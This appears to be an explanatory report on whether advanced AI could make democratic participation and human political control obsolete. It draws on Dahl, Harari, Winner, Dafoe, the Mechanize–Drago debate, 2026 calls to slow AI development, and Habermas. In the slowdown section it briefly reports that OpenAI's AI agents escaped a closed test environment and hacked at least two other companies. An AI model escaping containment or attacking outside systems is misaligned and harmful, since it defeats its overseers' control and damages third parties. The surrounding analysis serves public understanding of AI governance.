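# Whether advanced AI threatens democratic participation and human political control

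## What does it mean to say that AI could make democracy or human political control obsolete?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy roughly as a way of making decisions that bind every member of a group, with some kind of equality among the people who take part. The entry adds that this definition leaves open whether democracy is a good thing. Democracy was rare for most of recorded history. Some historians, philosophers and AI researchers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence could make it rare again, or could end human control over political and military decisions altogether. Others reply that such predictions present political choices as facts of nature, which benefits the people making those choices.

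Something becomes obsolete when the people who relied on it can get what they wanted from it some other way, as sails did when navies adopted steam. A coup that abolishes a parliament does not make it obsolete in this sense. Whether something is obsolete therefore depends on whose needs are considered. A general may find human judgment obsolete in a missile battery while the citizens who fund the battery disagree.

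In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person days, and that the length of those tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar et al., 2026) points out that AI already curates the news, helps governments allocate resources and informs the decisions of courts and public offices.

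### Participation, control and legitimacy

Political scientists usually define participation broadly. *Reconceptualising political participation* gives the definition that Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady proposed in 1995 and many scholars have since adopted. It covers any activity that directly or indirectly affects what a government does, or is intended to. Voting is the clearest example, but people also organise parties and unions, serve as jurors, councillors or soldiers, respond to government consultations, and protest when the government ignores their responses. Votes have legal force, whereas strikes and refusals to serve have force because somebody needs the workers or soldiers. If nobody needed them, strikes and refusals would lose that force even if the law never changed.

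In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) set five standards for a democratic process: members have equal opportunities to make their views known, their votes count equally, they have a fair chance to learn about the alternatives, they control the agenda, and the membership includes nearly all adults. Control of the agenda means that policies stay "always open to change by the members", which matters a good deal for AI.

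Political control here means people's power, through institutions, to decide what a state does and to reverse those decisions. It is broader than democracy, since a king and his ministers have political control of a war if they can start and stop it, even when their subjects have no say. AI could therefore shift power from citizens to a few officials, which would damage democracy but leave human control intact, or it could take power from the officials as well.

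To delegate is to hand a decision to another agent, with or without keeping the power to take it back. Every government delegates, since ministers cannot read every file. Dahl compares using experts in government to visiting a doctor. A patient may sensibly follow a doctor's recommendation, but that is no reason to give the doctor the power to decide whether the treatment goes ahead. A government can lose the power to take a decision back even if no one repeals it. If an agency dismisses the staff who knew how to do the work by hand, the minister still has the legal right to switch the software off but can no longer do so in practice.

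The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two common uses of "legitimacy." For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its people believed in its authority. Many philosophers mean instead that an authority has the right to rule, not merely that it secures enough obedience to function. This report uses the second sense, in which legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others. A foreign occupier might run the railways better than the elected ministers did and still lack that right. A survey that found wide trust in an algorithm would show that it had legitimacy in Weber's sense, but would not settle whether it had the right to rule.

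### One welfare decision, handled three ways

Suppose a city pays a man housing benefit, and a comparison of databases suggests he has a second income. The city has to decide whether to stop the payments.

If AI advises, the software gives a caseworker a risk score or a recommendation, and the payments don't change until the caseworker signs. An arrangement like this, in which a system cannot act until a person approves, is called a human in the loop. If AI decides unless overruled, the software sends the man a letter and stops the payments after, say, fourteen days, and a caseworker may cancel the order. If AI decides alone, the payments stop and no official reviews the case or has the authority to reopen it.

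If an AI system only advises a caseworker to stop a man's benefits, he keeps his money when the caseworker does nothing. If the system's decision takes effect unless the caseworker overrules it, the same inaction leaves him without money for rent.

The label on the procedure can mislead, however, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led to a different decision. If the man's file contains a letter from his employer showing that the second income belongs to someone else with the same name, a caseworker who reads it and still stops the payments because the score is high shows automation bias. A caseworker with eighty files to clear by Friday may never open the letter. That is due more to workload than to bias, but in both cases the man loses his rent and the software's advice has in effect determined the outcome. An inspector would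 learn more from the share of recommendations that caseworkers reject than from the official manual, though a low share could also mean that the recommendations are good.

It also matters who controls the rules, not only who decides each case. The city council decided that undeclared income ends the benefit, and it either set the threshold for suspicion or let a contractor set it. Suppose the software decides every case alone, but the council can inspect the results, change the threshold next month or scrap the system. Claimants have lost a human hearing, which is a serious loss, but political control survives. Now suppose a caseworker signs every letter, but nobody on the council understands how the software calculates the score, and the council has no alternative to the contractor's product. Political control is then mostly gone, even though a human is involved in every case.

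### Why participation might become obsolete

AI might make democracy obsolete if rulers no longer needed citizens. Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that elites shared power largely because they depended on the people they shared it with. Elites needed soldiers, and most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. They also needed taxes to pay for the wars and, as industry grew, educated workers. Democracies also handled information better than the Soviet Union's central planners. If machines fight, work and process the information, giving people the vote could become, in von Knebel's words, "a purely costly endeavor".

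Several conditions must hold for this to happen. People must have won the vote because those in power depended on them, and von Knebel's review shows that the evidence for this is patchy. The theory that elites gave way because citizens had guns has little support across countries, and modern democracies are too young to provide much data. Machines would also have to replace most soldiers, workers and taxpayers, because a government that still needs a fifth of its people still has to bargain with that fifth. Finally, whoever commands the machines would have to want to withdraw political rights and be able to overcome courts, parties and habits that may no longer depend on the original bargain.

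A different argument is that AI might make better decisions than people do, so citizens would gain by leaving decisions to it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, used chess as a warning. For several years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and computers outplayed computers alone. Then the human partners stopped adding anything. In December 2017 Google's program AlphaZero, after teaching itself the game for four hours, won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion. Harari suggested that people might likewise stop adding anything to the work of computers in policing, medicine and banking.

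Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, but people who argue about housing benefit disagree about how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable to catch one fraud. Dahl's view is that evidence is necessary for deciding such trade-offs but never sufficient. The argument that AI would govern better therefore needs an agreed standard of "better", or at least a reason to let a machine apply a contested one. METR's finding that models are strong on checkable tasks and weaker on judgment roughly matches this distinction. The weakness in judgment may well be temporary, but people will probably keep disagreeing about goals.

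AI should also be compared with the electorate as a whole, because software that outperforms the average voter may not outperform an election. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, proved that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost always right. If 10,000 voters choose between two options and each has a 51 percent chance of picking the correct one, the majority picks it about 98 percent of the time. (The encyclopedia entry on democracy gives 99.97 percent, apparently by mistake; the binomial formula gives 97.7.) Real voters share parties and newspapers, so they are far from independent, and the theorem overstates how reliable real elections are. Even if an AI system made better decisions than the whole electorate, it would remain an open question whether it had the right to make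 them. That is the worry behind "algocracy", the philosopher John Danaher's word for government in which algorithms structure and limit human participation.

People might also be too slow. This worry is older than modern AI and comes mainly from nuclear weapons. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a study of whether such weapons are compatible with democracy, traces secrecy and the concentration of power in the executive to particular assumptions about strategy, which governments could change. It finds no such remedy for the speed and destructiveness of nuclear war itself. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes Dahl's related complaint that the public had handed "decisions of incalculable importance" to a small group, and that it was far from clear how the public could recapture control. Faster weapons could cause that small group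 to lose control as well.

Slowness makes people obsolete only if the side that waits does worse, rules written in calm conditions cannot settle the matter beforehand, and rivals cannot agree to slow down together. Very little of ordinary politics meets these conditions. A pension reform, for example, does not fail because parliament took a year over it. But competition can produce a milder version of the same pressure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes companies that would prefer to keep their human employees but replace them anyway because more automated rivals leave them no choice.

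Finally, elections might continue but decide little. Harari wrote of "a facade of free choice and free voting". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, also says that democratic processes might "persist formally but become less meaningful". This would be more a result of people losing power than a cause of it, since a ruler who no longer needs voters may find it easier to ignore them than to abolish the vote.

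Dahl described a version of this that needs no technology. The richest members of an association accept free discussion and equal votes, on condition that an executive committee, open only to them, chooses what the meeting may discuss. The rich then never lose a vote, even though nobody tampers with the ballots. AI could produce something similar in two ways. It could shape what voters want, which would require manipulation much more reliable than political advertising. Or governments could run their administration on AI systems so complex that elected officials could not redirect them and could review them only with the help of more AI. Turnout figures would not reveal either problem. A better test is whether a new majority can change a policy and have the change reach the people it concerns. In the housing case, the test is whether a council elected on a promise to end automatic suspensions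 can end them.

### "Will", "could" and "ought"

Harari's October 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, adapted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, is a good early example of how these arguments reach the public and how they mix predictions of differing confidence with recommendations. Harari wrote that liberal democracy and free markets "might become obsolete", that AI "will almost certainly" help the powerful consolidate their power, and that people "must regulate the ownership of data" to prevent the worst.

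Showing that AI could make democracy obsolete requires a plausible mechanism, and Harari offers one. He argues that twentieth-century dictatorships made bad decisions because no central office could process all the information it collected. Machine learning improves with more data, so a state that ignores privacy and pools everything might turn that weakness into an advantage. A bigger database does not obviously help a ruler whose subordinates falsify the entries, but it is still fair to say this could happen. AI could also make lawmaking more democratic. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that AI might alert people to proposed laws that affect them and take over some of the work of responding, though it expresses doubt that people should accept full replacement.

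Claiming that AI will make democracy obsolete requires much more support than claiming that it could, because the writer must explain why nobody who could prevent the outcome would do so. Harari's 2018 essay gives part of an explanation. Parliaments and parties seemed unlikely to head off the darker scenarios because technological disruption was not a leading item on the political agenda, and ordinary people would find it very hard to stop giving away their data. That accounts for inaction in 2018, but a political agenda can change. Two of the essay's forecasts are also conditional. Its summary says that AI will concentrate power "if we don't take steps to stop it", and its last pages propose steps. Its prediction that "democratic politics will mutate into an emotional puppet show" applies once somebody learns to manipulate feelings reliably and cheaply. Harari was too cautious in forecasting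 that human intelligence would likely far exceed computer intelligence in numerous fields for at least a few more decades. In programming and mathematics, that lead lasted less than a decade.

Harari wrote that once people let AI choose their careers and spouses, elections "might cease to make sense". Whether they would depends on what elections are for. A better way of finding the right answer weakens the case for elections if that is their purpose, but not if their purpose is to give people an equal say over rules that the state will force them to obey. Harari dreaded the outcome, but someone else could accept every factual claim in his essay and welcome it, because a forecast doesn't settle what ought to happen.

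The most common mistake in this debate is to argue that people should adapt to the change because it is coming. This does not follow even when the forecast is sound. The argument can also help the forecast come true, because people who believe they have no choice have little reason to use the choice they still have. Anyone who defends the forecast has to explain why societies could not choose otherwise. The usual explanation is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how societies organise themselves.

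## Does technology decide how societies are governed?

Technological determinism combines two claims. The first is that technologies arrive in an order nobody picks, because each builds on earlier ones and somebody will make whatever has become possible. The second is that the tools a society uses largely determine how its people work, fight and govern themselves. A person can accept one claim and reject the other. For example, someone might think the steam engine was bound to appear roughly when it did, but that a country full of steam engines could be a republic, a monarchy or a dictatorship.

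The political theorist Langdon Winner described the strong form of this view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) as the idea that technology develops from an internal dynamic alone and then moulds society "unmediated by any other influence". Hardly anyone defends this idea, and its predictions have a poor record. Karl Marx expected the railways to dissolve India's caste system, but castes still exist there more than 170 years after the railways arrived.

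In the weak form of technological determinism, technology makes some arrangements easier or safer than others, but people still choose among them. *Water Above the Ocean*, a blog post by keller, a self-described technodeterminist, gives the example of farming. Rice growers need shared irrigation and have to agree on when to drain the fields, while a single family can grow wheat by itself, so rice pushes villages towards collective control. The weak form is hard to dispute, but it supports only the forecast that AI might make self-government harder. Anyone who predicts that AI will end self-government needs something closer to the strong form, or a mechanism that makes the harder choices impossible to sustain.

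### Low bridges and atom bombs

Winner rejected the strong form but also thought that social scientists had overcorrected by studying only the people behind machines and ignoring the machines themselves. Choosing one workable design over another can settle a political question. Winner's best-known example is the roughly two hundred low overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography, says Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, off the roads to his park at Jones Beach. Scholars still argue about whether that was his motive.

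The case of Cyrus McCormick II is firmer. In the mid-1880s McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for a reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, so efficiency cannot explain the purchase. The company dropped them after three years, but by then McCormick had used them to destroy the skilled moulders' union, because unskilled workers could run them.

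A design can also redistribute power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only big farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had removed about 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s.

Winner contrasts all of these with technologies that come with a form of authority attached. The atom bomb is the obvious one. Whoever owns a bomb has to keep it under a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command, closed to any influence that might make its use unpredictable, and Winner holds that this is as true for a democracy as for a dictatorship. No clever redesign gets around it. (How far a state could hand that chain of command to a machine is a separate matter.)

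Some claims of this kind hold that a technology *requires* a political arrangement, and others that it is only *strongly compatible* with one. The atomic bomb requires a chain of command. Advocates of solar power in the 1970s said only that it suited local self-government, and Winner thought even this would depend on how people built and ran the systems. The claims also differ in who has to live under the arrangement. People who handle the bomb must obey orders, but France and the United States have the bomb and still hold elections. Winner worried that this obedience might spread. The legal scholar Russell Ayres warned that if power stations ran on recycled plutonium and a thief got hold of some, hardly anyone would be able to argue against ransacking the whole country to recover it.

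AI is too broad a category for a single answer. The software in the housing benefit example is plainly flexible. A council can set the threshold, decide whether payments stop by default, and insist on being able to read the rules, and each choice distributes power differently with much the same code. Building the most advanced models takes enormous computing resources that only a few companies can pay for. That looks strongly compatible with concentrated power, though nobody has shown that it requires such concentration. A missile defence that has to react within seconds is the nearest AI equivalent of Winner's bomb. Anyone who forecasts that AI as such will end democratic government therefore has to specify which uses would do so.

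Winner adds that people have the most latitude when they first introduce a system, and lose it as money, equipment and habits build up around the original choice. A government that expects to fix its automated administration later may find it has less room to do so than at the start.

### The view from far away

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and published the resulting theory in 2015. He discussed it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

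Dafoe found that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as an insult, and for several different claims. Technological politics is the idea that people pursue political ends through design, as Robert Moses did in Winner's account. Technological momentum means that a system gets harder to change once people have invested in it, as Americans did when they spread their cities out around the car. Other writers stress unintended consequences, which leave societies facing one surprise after another with nobody in control. Finally, some scholars point to long-run trends that seem to continue regardless of what anyone wants, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. These trends are the threat to human control in general, because momentum can be reversed at some expense, as when a city tears up a motorway.

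Historians who study how particular people built a particular bicycle or aeroplane usually conclude that things could have gone differently, while scholars who compare centuries and continents usually conclude that they could not have. Dafoe thinks both can be right, each at its own scale. Suppose some scientists explain waves by the wind, others explain them by thrown stones, and another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss the Moon merely because nobody had yet worked out how it could pull on the sea.

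Comparing macrohistory to the tides is a bit generous to macrohistory. People can observe the tides twice a day on any coast, but history has run only once, and its societies have copied one another for much of it, so they are not independent cases. Still, Dafoe accepts that a pattern without a mechanism is weak evidence, and he offers a mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism.

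Dafoe's summary is that technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A new technology makes new ways of living possible without forcing anyone to adopt them. But if one group adopts them and gains wealth or military strength, its neighbours have to do the same or risk losing resources, and sometimes territory, to that group. Over a long enough period, the ways of living that remain are those that can withstand this competition, whatever people would have preferred.

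Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe's account is a little too simple, since Japanese farmers went on using guns against animals, but the country did let its firearms fall far behind Europe's. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could from the West. Japan had a real choice for two centuries, and lost it when a stronger power arrived. It probably kept that choice for so long largely because it was surrounded by sea. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppes would never have had so long.

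Dafoe raises two weaknesses in the theory. First, military competition has declined a great deal, so the pressure that broke Japan's isolation may be weaker today. Second, governments usually imagine the threat and adapt before anyone sends a warship, which makes the theory hard to test. If a government automates its ministries because it fears falling behind, one observer can attribute the decision to competition and another to a belief about competition, and the same events will fit both explanations.

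### Two percentage points a year

A hypothetical example shows how competition could put pressure on governments even if no state attacks another. Ten states start with equal economies. Five let AI systems make most economic and administrative decisions, and their economies grow by 4 percent a year. The other five keep people in charge and grow by 2 percent. After 35 years, the automating economies are about 3.95 times their original size (1.04^35), and the others are about 2.00 times theirs (1.02^35). The automating group's combined economy is then nearly twice as large as the other group's, and its share of the ten states' output has risen from a half to about two thirds.

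Each state chose freely and kept to its choice, but most of the output now comes from states where machines make the decisions, an overall result that nobody voted for.

The example's conclusion depends mostly on the growth gap, and the example assumes without argument that this gap comes from automating *decisions*. A state might get nearly all of the extra growth from automated factories and laboratories while its parliament debates the budget as slowly as before. If so, the states that grow fastest need not be the ones that gave up political control.

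The gap also has to last. If, after ten years, the slower states copy whatever works, the faster states' lead stays at only about 21 percent.

What the larger economies do with their size also matters. The slower states in the example are still twice as rich as they were. They are in trouble if the richer states threaten them, buy up their industries or attract their best people. Otherwise they may be quite content, as plenty of small countries with large neighbours are.

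If only one of the ten states automates, its share of output rises from 10 percent to 18 percent in 35 years and takes about 113 years to reach half. That is too slow to transform the world within a politician's career, but fear could spread automation much faster. If the other nine governments project the first state's growth forward and automate the next year to be safe, all ten will have automated almost at once. The prediction then depends on what governments believe about the growth gap, and they may form those beliefs before anyone has measured it. They could also agree to limit automation, a possibility the example implicitly excludes.

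### Is the future of AI already written?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes a strongly determinist view of AI. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argues that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. Luke Drago, who answered them section by section in *Technocalvinism*, also has a company, Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individual people economically useful. Both sides therefore have an interest in winning people over, but whose interests a belief in inevitability serves is a separate question from whether the belief is true.

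Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders begin with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They estimate that the computing power needed to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

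Drago accepts that inventions come in clusters but denies that this fixes their order, because "you do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields". That seems right. A list of things that two people invented at once also leaves out everything that nobody chose to invent. Hall and Héroult were only partly independent, since they shared a body of chemistry and a market for cheap metal. These cases do show that no single inventor or company can keep an idea out of the world once many others are close to it. That is important for AI, but it is far from showing that the future is fixed.

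The essay's next premise is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigated fields, street grids, money and the number zero. They also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. This comparison is the only evidence about government that Barnett and colleagues offer.

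Drago's best counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had paved causeways, one over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads on their backs. The historians may be right, since a wheel is much less useful without an ox. But if so, what a society adopts depends on its surroundings as well as on what it knows, which already weakens the claim that all societies end up with the same tools. Drago also notes that peoples in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state bureaucracy and coordinated in other ways.

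The evidence on government counts even more strongly against technological determinism, because societies with similar technology have had different forms of government. Tlaxcala, a neighbour and enemy of the Aztecs, had broadly the same technology as they did but no king. Cortés wrote to Charles V in 1520 that its government resembled those of Venice and Genoa, which were republics with much the same tools as monarchical Spain.

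Barnett and colleagues then turn to failed bans. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have held back nuclear power, but they attribute this to the availability of coal, gas and dams as substitutes. They consider nuclear weapons the real test, because these have no substitute and states kept building them. Human cloning looks like a true exception, but they answer that it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little.

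Drago objects that the claim has narrowed from the view that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible to a view about technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage. He thinks the narrower claim can't be falsified, because whenever people hold a technology back, a determinist can say that its advantage must not have been decisive. This is a fair criticism of how the founders handle their examples, but they could repair the theory by judging a technology's advantage from what generals and investors thought before it was adopted or held back.

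Nuclear weapons also fit the theory less well than its proponents suppose. They offer about as decisive an advantage as anything ever built, yet only nine of nearly two hundred states have them. Many more could have built them but did not, because of treaties, alliances and pressure. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries after the Silk Road opened, even though anyone who learned the secret stood to get rich.

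Drago's favourite example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, but governments and investors paid for them anyway, and the price fell until they could compete. This shows that people can deliberately bring a technology forward, but not that they can do without one they already depend on, as a ban on powerful AI would require. Dafoe is more doubtful about this kind of steering, because someone would have to find two workable paths that others are not already pursuing and foresee the consequences of each, and both tasks are very hard.

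Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the founders' essay treats humanity's current poor coordination as permanent. He thinks people are slowly getting better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among the technological paths open to it. He doesn't prove this trend, but the essay's argument still has a large gap. The failed bans it cites were mostly attempts by one government, or a few, to control everybody else, so they are little evidence of what happens when the main rivals agree.

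The last premise is that full automation will outcompete tools that help people work. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas factories can mass-produce robots that clean many rooms without people. Drago replied in 2025 that tools that assist people were already earning money while autonomous agents were still unreliable, and that a bigger market would make the tools improve faster. The point about agents is weaker now that they are much more reliable and the best models finish tasks that take a person days. Drago acknowledged that both futures were speculative. On this premise, Barnett and colleagues are probably right about the direction, at least for work where buyers care only about the result.

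The essay's remaining claim is conditional. If a technology brings a quick and very large advantage and has no good substitute, and the leading rivals can't bind one another, then one country's refusal will not stop it. This is Dafoe's mechanism without the claim that the whole future is fixed.

Even timing matters more than the founders allow. Keller argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but that Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. People who call an outcome inevitable still have to specify which version they mean, because the same outcome can come about in very different ways.

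### From work to government

Barnett and colleagues conclude that machines will do the work, but they don't argue that machines will rule, a claim that would need another premise.

One possibility is that governments stop answering to citizens whose labour they no longer need. This is why the essay alarms keller, who shares much of the founders' determinism. For a good life, people without economic value would have to depend on the kindness of rulers or on the power of a population that no longer produces anything, and keller calls neither a good bet. This claim is about bargaining power, so evidence from states that live on oil revenue is more directly relevant than evidence about the invention of the telephone.

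The other possibility is that states that hand political decisions to AI outcompete states that don't. The history of industrialization only partly supports this kind of determinism. Competition forced Japan to acquire steamships, factories and a modern army, and no great power could remain feudal. But the industrial powers Japan copied included a republic, a parliamentary monarchy and several empires, and in the 1930s the leading industrial countries ranged from Roosevelt's America to Stalin's Soviet Union. Industry narrowed the range of possible governments but, for several generations at least, did not settle who should control the state.

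AI could narrow the range further, because it can take over decisions as well as production. Dafoe mentions a case in which technology affected how a service was governed. Britain ran its electricity through small local systems, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited British ideas of local democracy. Around the Second World War these became too costly, and the country moved to a national grid. Britain lost local control of its power stations but kept political control in the wider sense, because Parliament made the decision and could have chosen otherwise.

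### Trying to slow down

In 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI asked governments to help them slow its development, which makes that year a useful test of whether anyone can control the direction of the technology.

In June, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident had forced it to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement asking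 for help in building the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They were not yet asking for a slowdown. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and published an essay in favour of slowing down AI. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, but President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or deploying them internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block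 models it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

If Amodei is right, the constraint on the plan is tight. In the same essay, he put the lead of American labs over Chinese ones at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if it stopped all progress. The actual delay would be shorter, since people could go on working with older models. But the wait would recur with each new generation, and China would not have to match it. An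 American law could impose a few delays of this size without giving up the lead, but a long one would require China's cooperation.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks the companies don't need a law. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted, and if their models scare them, they can simply slow down. If Sacks is right, determinism about AI is badly wrong, because two executives could change its course by agreeing to. But his argument relies on no other company being close to the frontier, and Google has released four new Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Sacks also concedes that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei answers that rules have to cover the labs that won't cooperate. Such rules are the usual solution when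 anyone who holds back alone does worse.

Several other objections assume that steering AI would work, and object to who would be in control. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy rules would crush new companies and leave the incumbents in charge. From the other direction, Congressman Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. These are ordinary political disagreements about power and risk, and it would be odd to argue over whether a law will be too effective or too weak if nobody could influence the technology.

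Companies have taken only modest steps so far. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it keeps new frontier models out of research on their successors for 14 days, except for safety work. It chose these limits even though they put it at some disadvantage in a race with other companies. This fits Dafoe's view, since he expects individual decisions to matter in the short run, and the Mechanize founders could dismiss it as mere delay. A harder test would be a rule that binds both American and Chinese labs and holds when one of them expects to gain by breaking it. No such rule exists yet.

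Delay helps political control only if somebody uses the time. In July, members of the House introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". More than four months later, Amodei was still publishing an outline of what a law might contain. Ninety days is long enough for evaluators to examine a new model, but a legislature moving at that pace would need much longer to decide what to do about it.

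## Is the claim that AI will take over politics an ideology?

The founders of Mechanize sell automation and also argue that nobody can stop it. They may be right, but critics of technology have long distrusted this combination, which they call ideology. In the critical sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs that presents an arrangement serving some people as natural or unavoidable. If the forecast that machines will take over political decisions is an ideology, the people who repeat it are also discouraging everyone else from trying to prevent the takeover.

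The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the classic version of this argument in his 1968 essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. He was answering several German writers, including Helmut Schelsky and Arnold Gehlen, whose accounts of scientific progress he thought excused it. He went through the main steps in a lecture from the same year, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (Habermas, 1968).

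### Nothing left to decide

Habermas separates technical questions, which are about the best means to a goal people have already settled, from what he calls practical questions, which are about the rules people should live by together. In the housing benefit case, whether the software matched the right two records is a technical question, which an engineer can answer without consulting any tenants. Whether the city should stop a man's rent money on suspicion alone is a practical question. Nobody can answer it by testing the software, so people have to give each other reasons and then decide.

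Under early capitalism, people could justify differences in wealth by saying that workers and employers exchanged labour for wages as equals. Wealth then seemed to result from many fair bargains rather than political decisions. From the late nineteenth century, governments stepped in to prevent economic crises, and this justification failed because a state that visibly manages the economy has to explain whom it manages it for. Governments could not appeal to tradition, as kings had. According to Habermas, they instead offered welfare in the form of job security, a stable income and a chance to get ahead. Politics became a matter of preventing breakdowns, which is technical work that doesn't depend on public discussion. Too much discussion might lead people to question the system itself.

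Citizens of a democracy still need some reason to accept this. Habermas, following the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, argued that science and technology supply it. Industrial laboratories and state-funded research, much of it military, had merged into one system, and the economic growth that paid for welfare had come to depend on it. Because research seemed to advance by its own laws, society seemed to develop by them too, and politicians could apparently only meet the demands of progress as they arose. Voters would still choose between rival teams of administrators, but they would decide nothing else.

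Habermas considered this picture false because social interests still set the direction and pace of research. He also thought it was harder to attack than older ideologies. When employers called wages a fair exchange, workers could show that the exchange was unfair, but a government that promises only to keep things running makes no claim about justice that people could hold it to.

The argument fits a minister who says the country must automate its offices because the technology is coming anyway, but it fits the public debate less well. Habermas predicted a population that has stopped arguing about such questions, whereas in 2026 members of Congress are arguing about permanent bans on some kinds of AI. He did expect the arrangement to be fragile, because people who receive money and leisure but no common goals have little reason to support it.

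### Whose efficiency?

Marcuse (1964) had gone further in *One-Dimensional Man*, arguing that rich societies control their members with "Technology rather than Terror", through efficiency and a rising standard of living. In his view, powerful interests choose how a society uses its knowledge, and once factories and offices are built around that choice, people stop seeing the alternatives. He concluded that a freer society would need a different kind of technology.

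Habermas found the call for a different kind of technology romantic. As Oraldi (2023) explains in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, he regarded technology as a project of the whole human species. Glasses improve eyesight, hammers add strength, and washing machines take over work that people did by hand. On this view, people need to keep technical thinking out of practical questions, not replace the technology itself.

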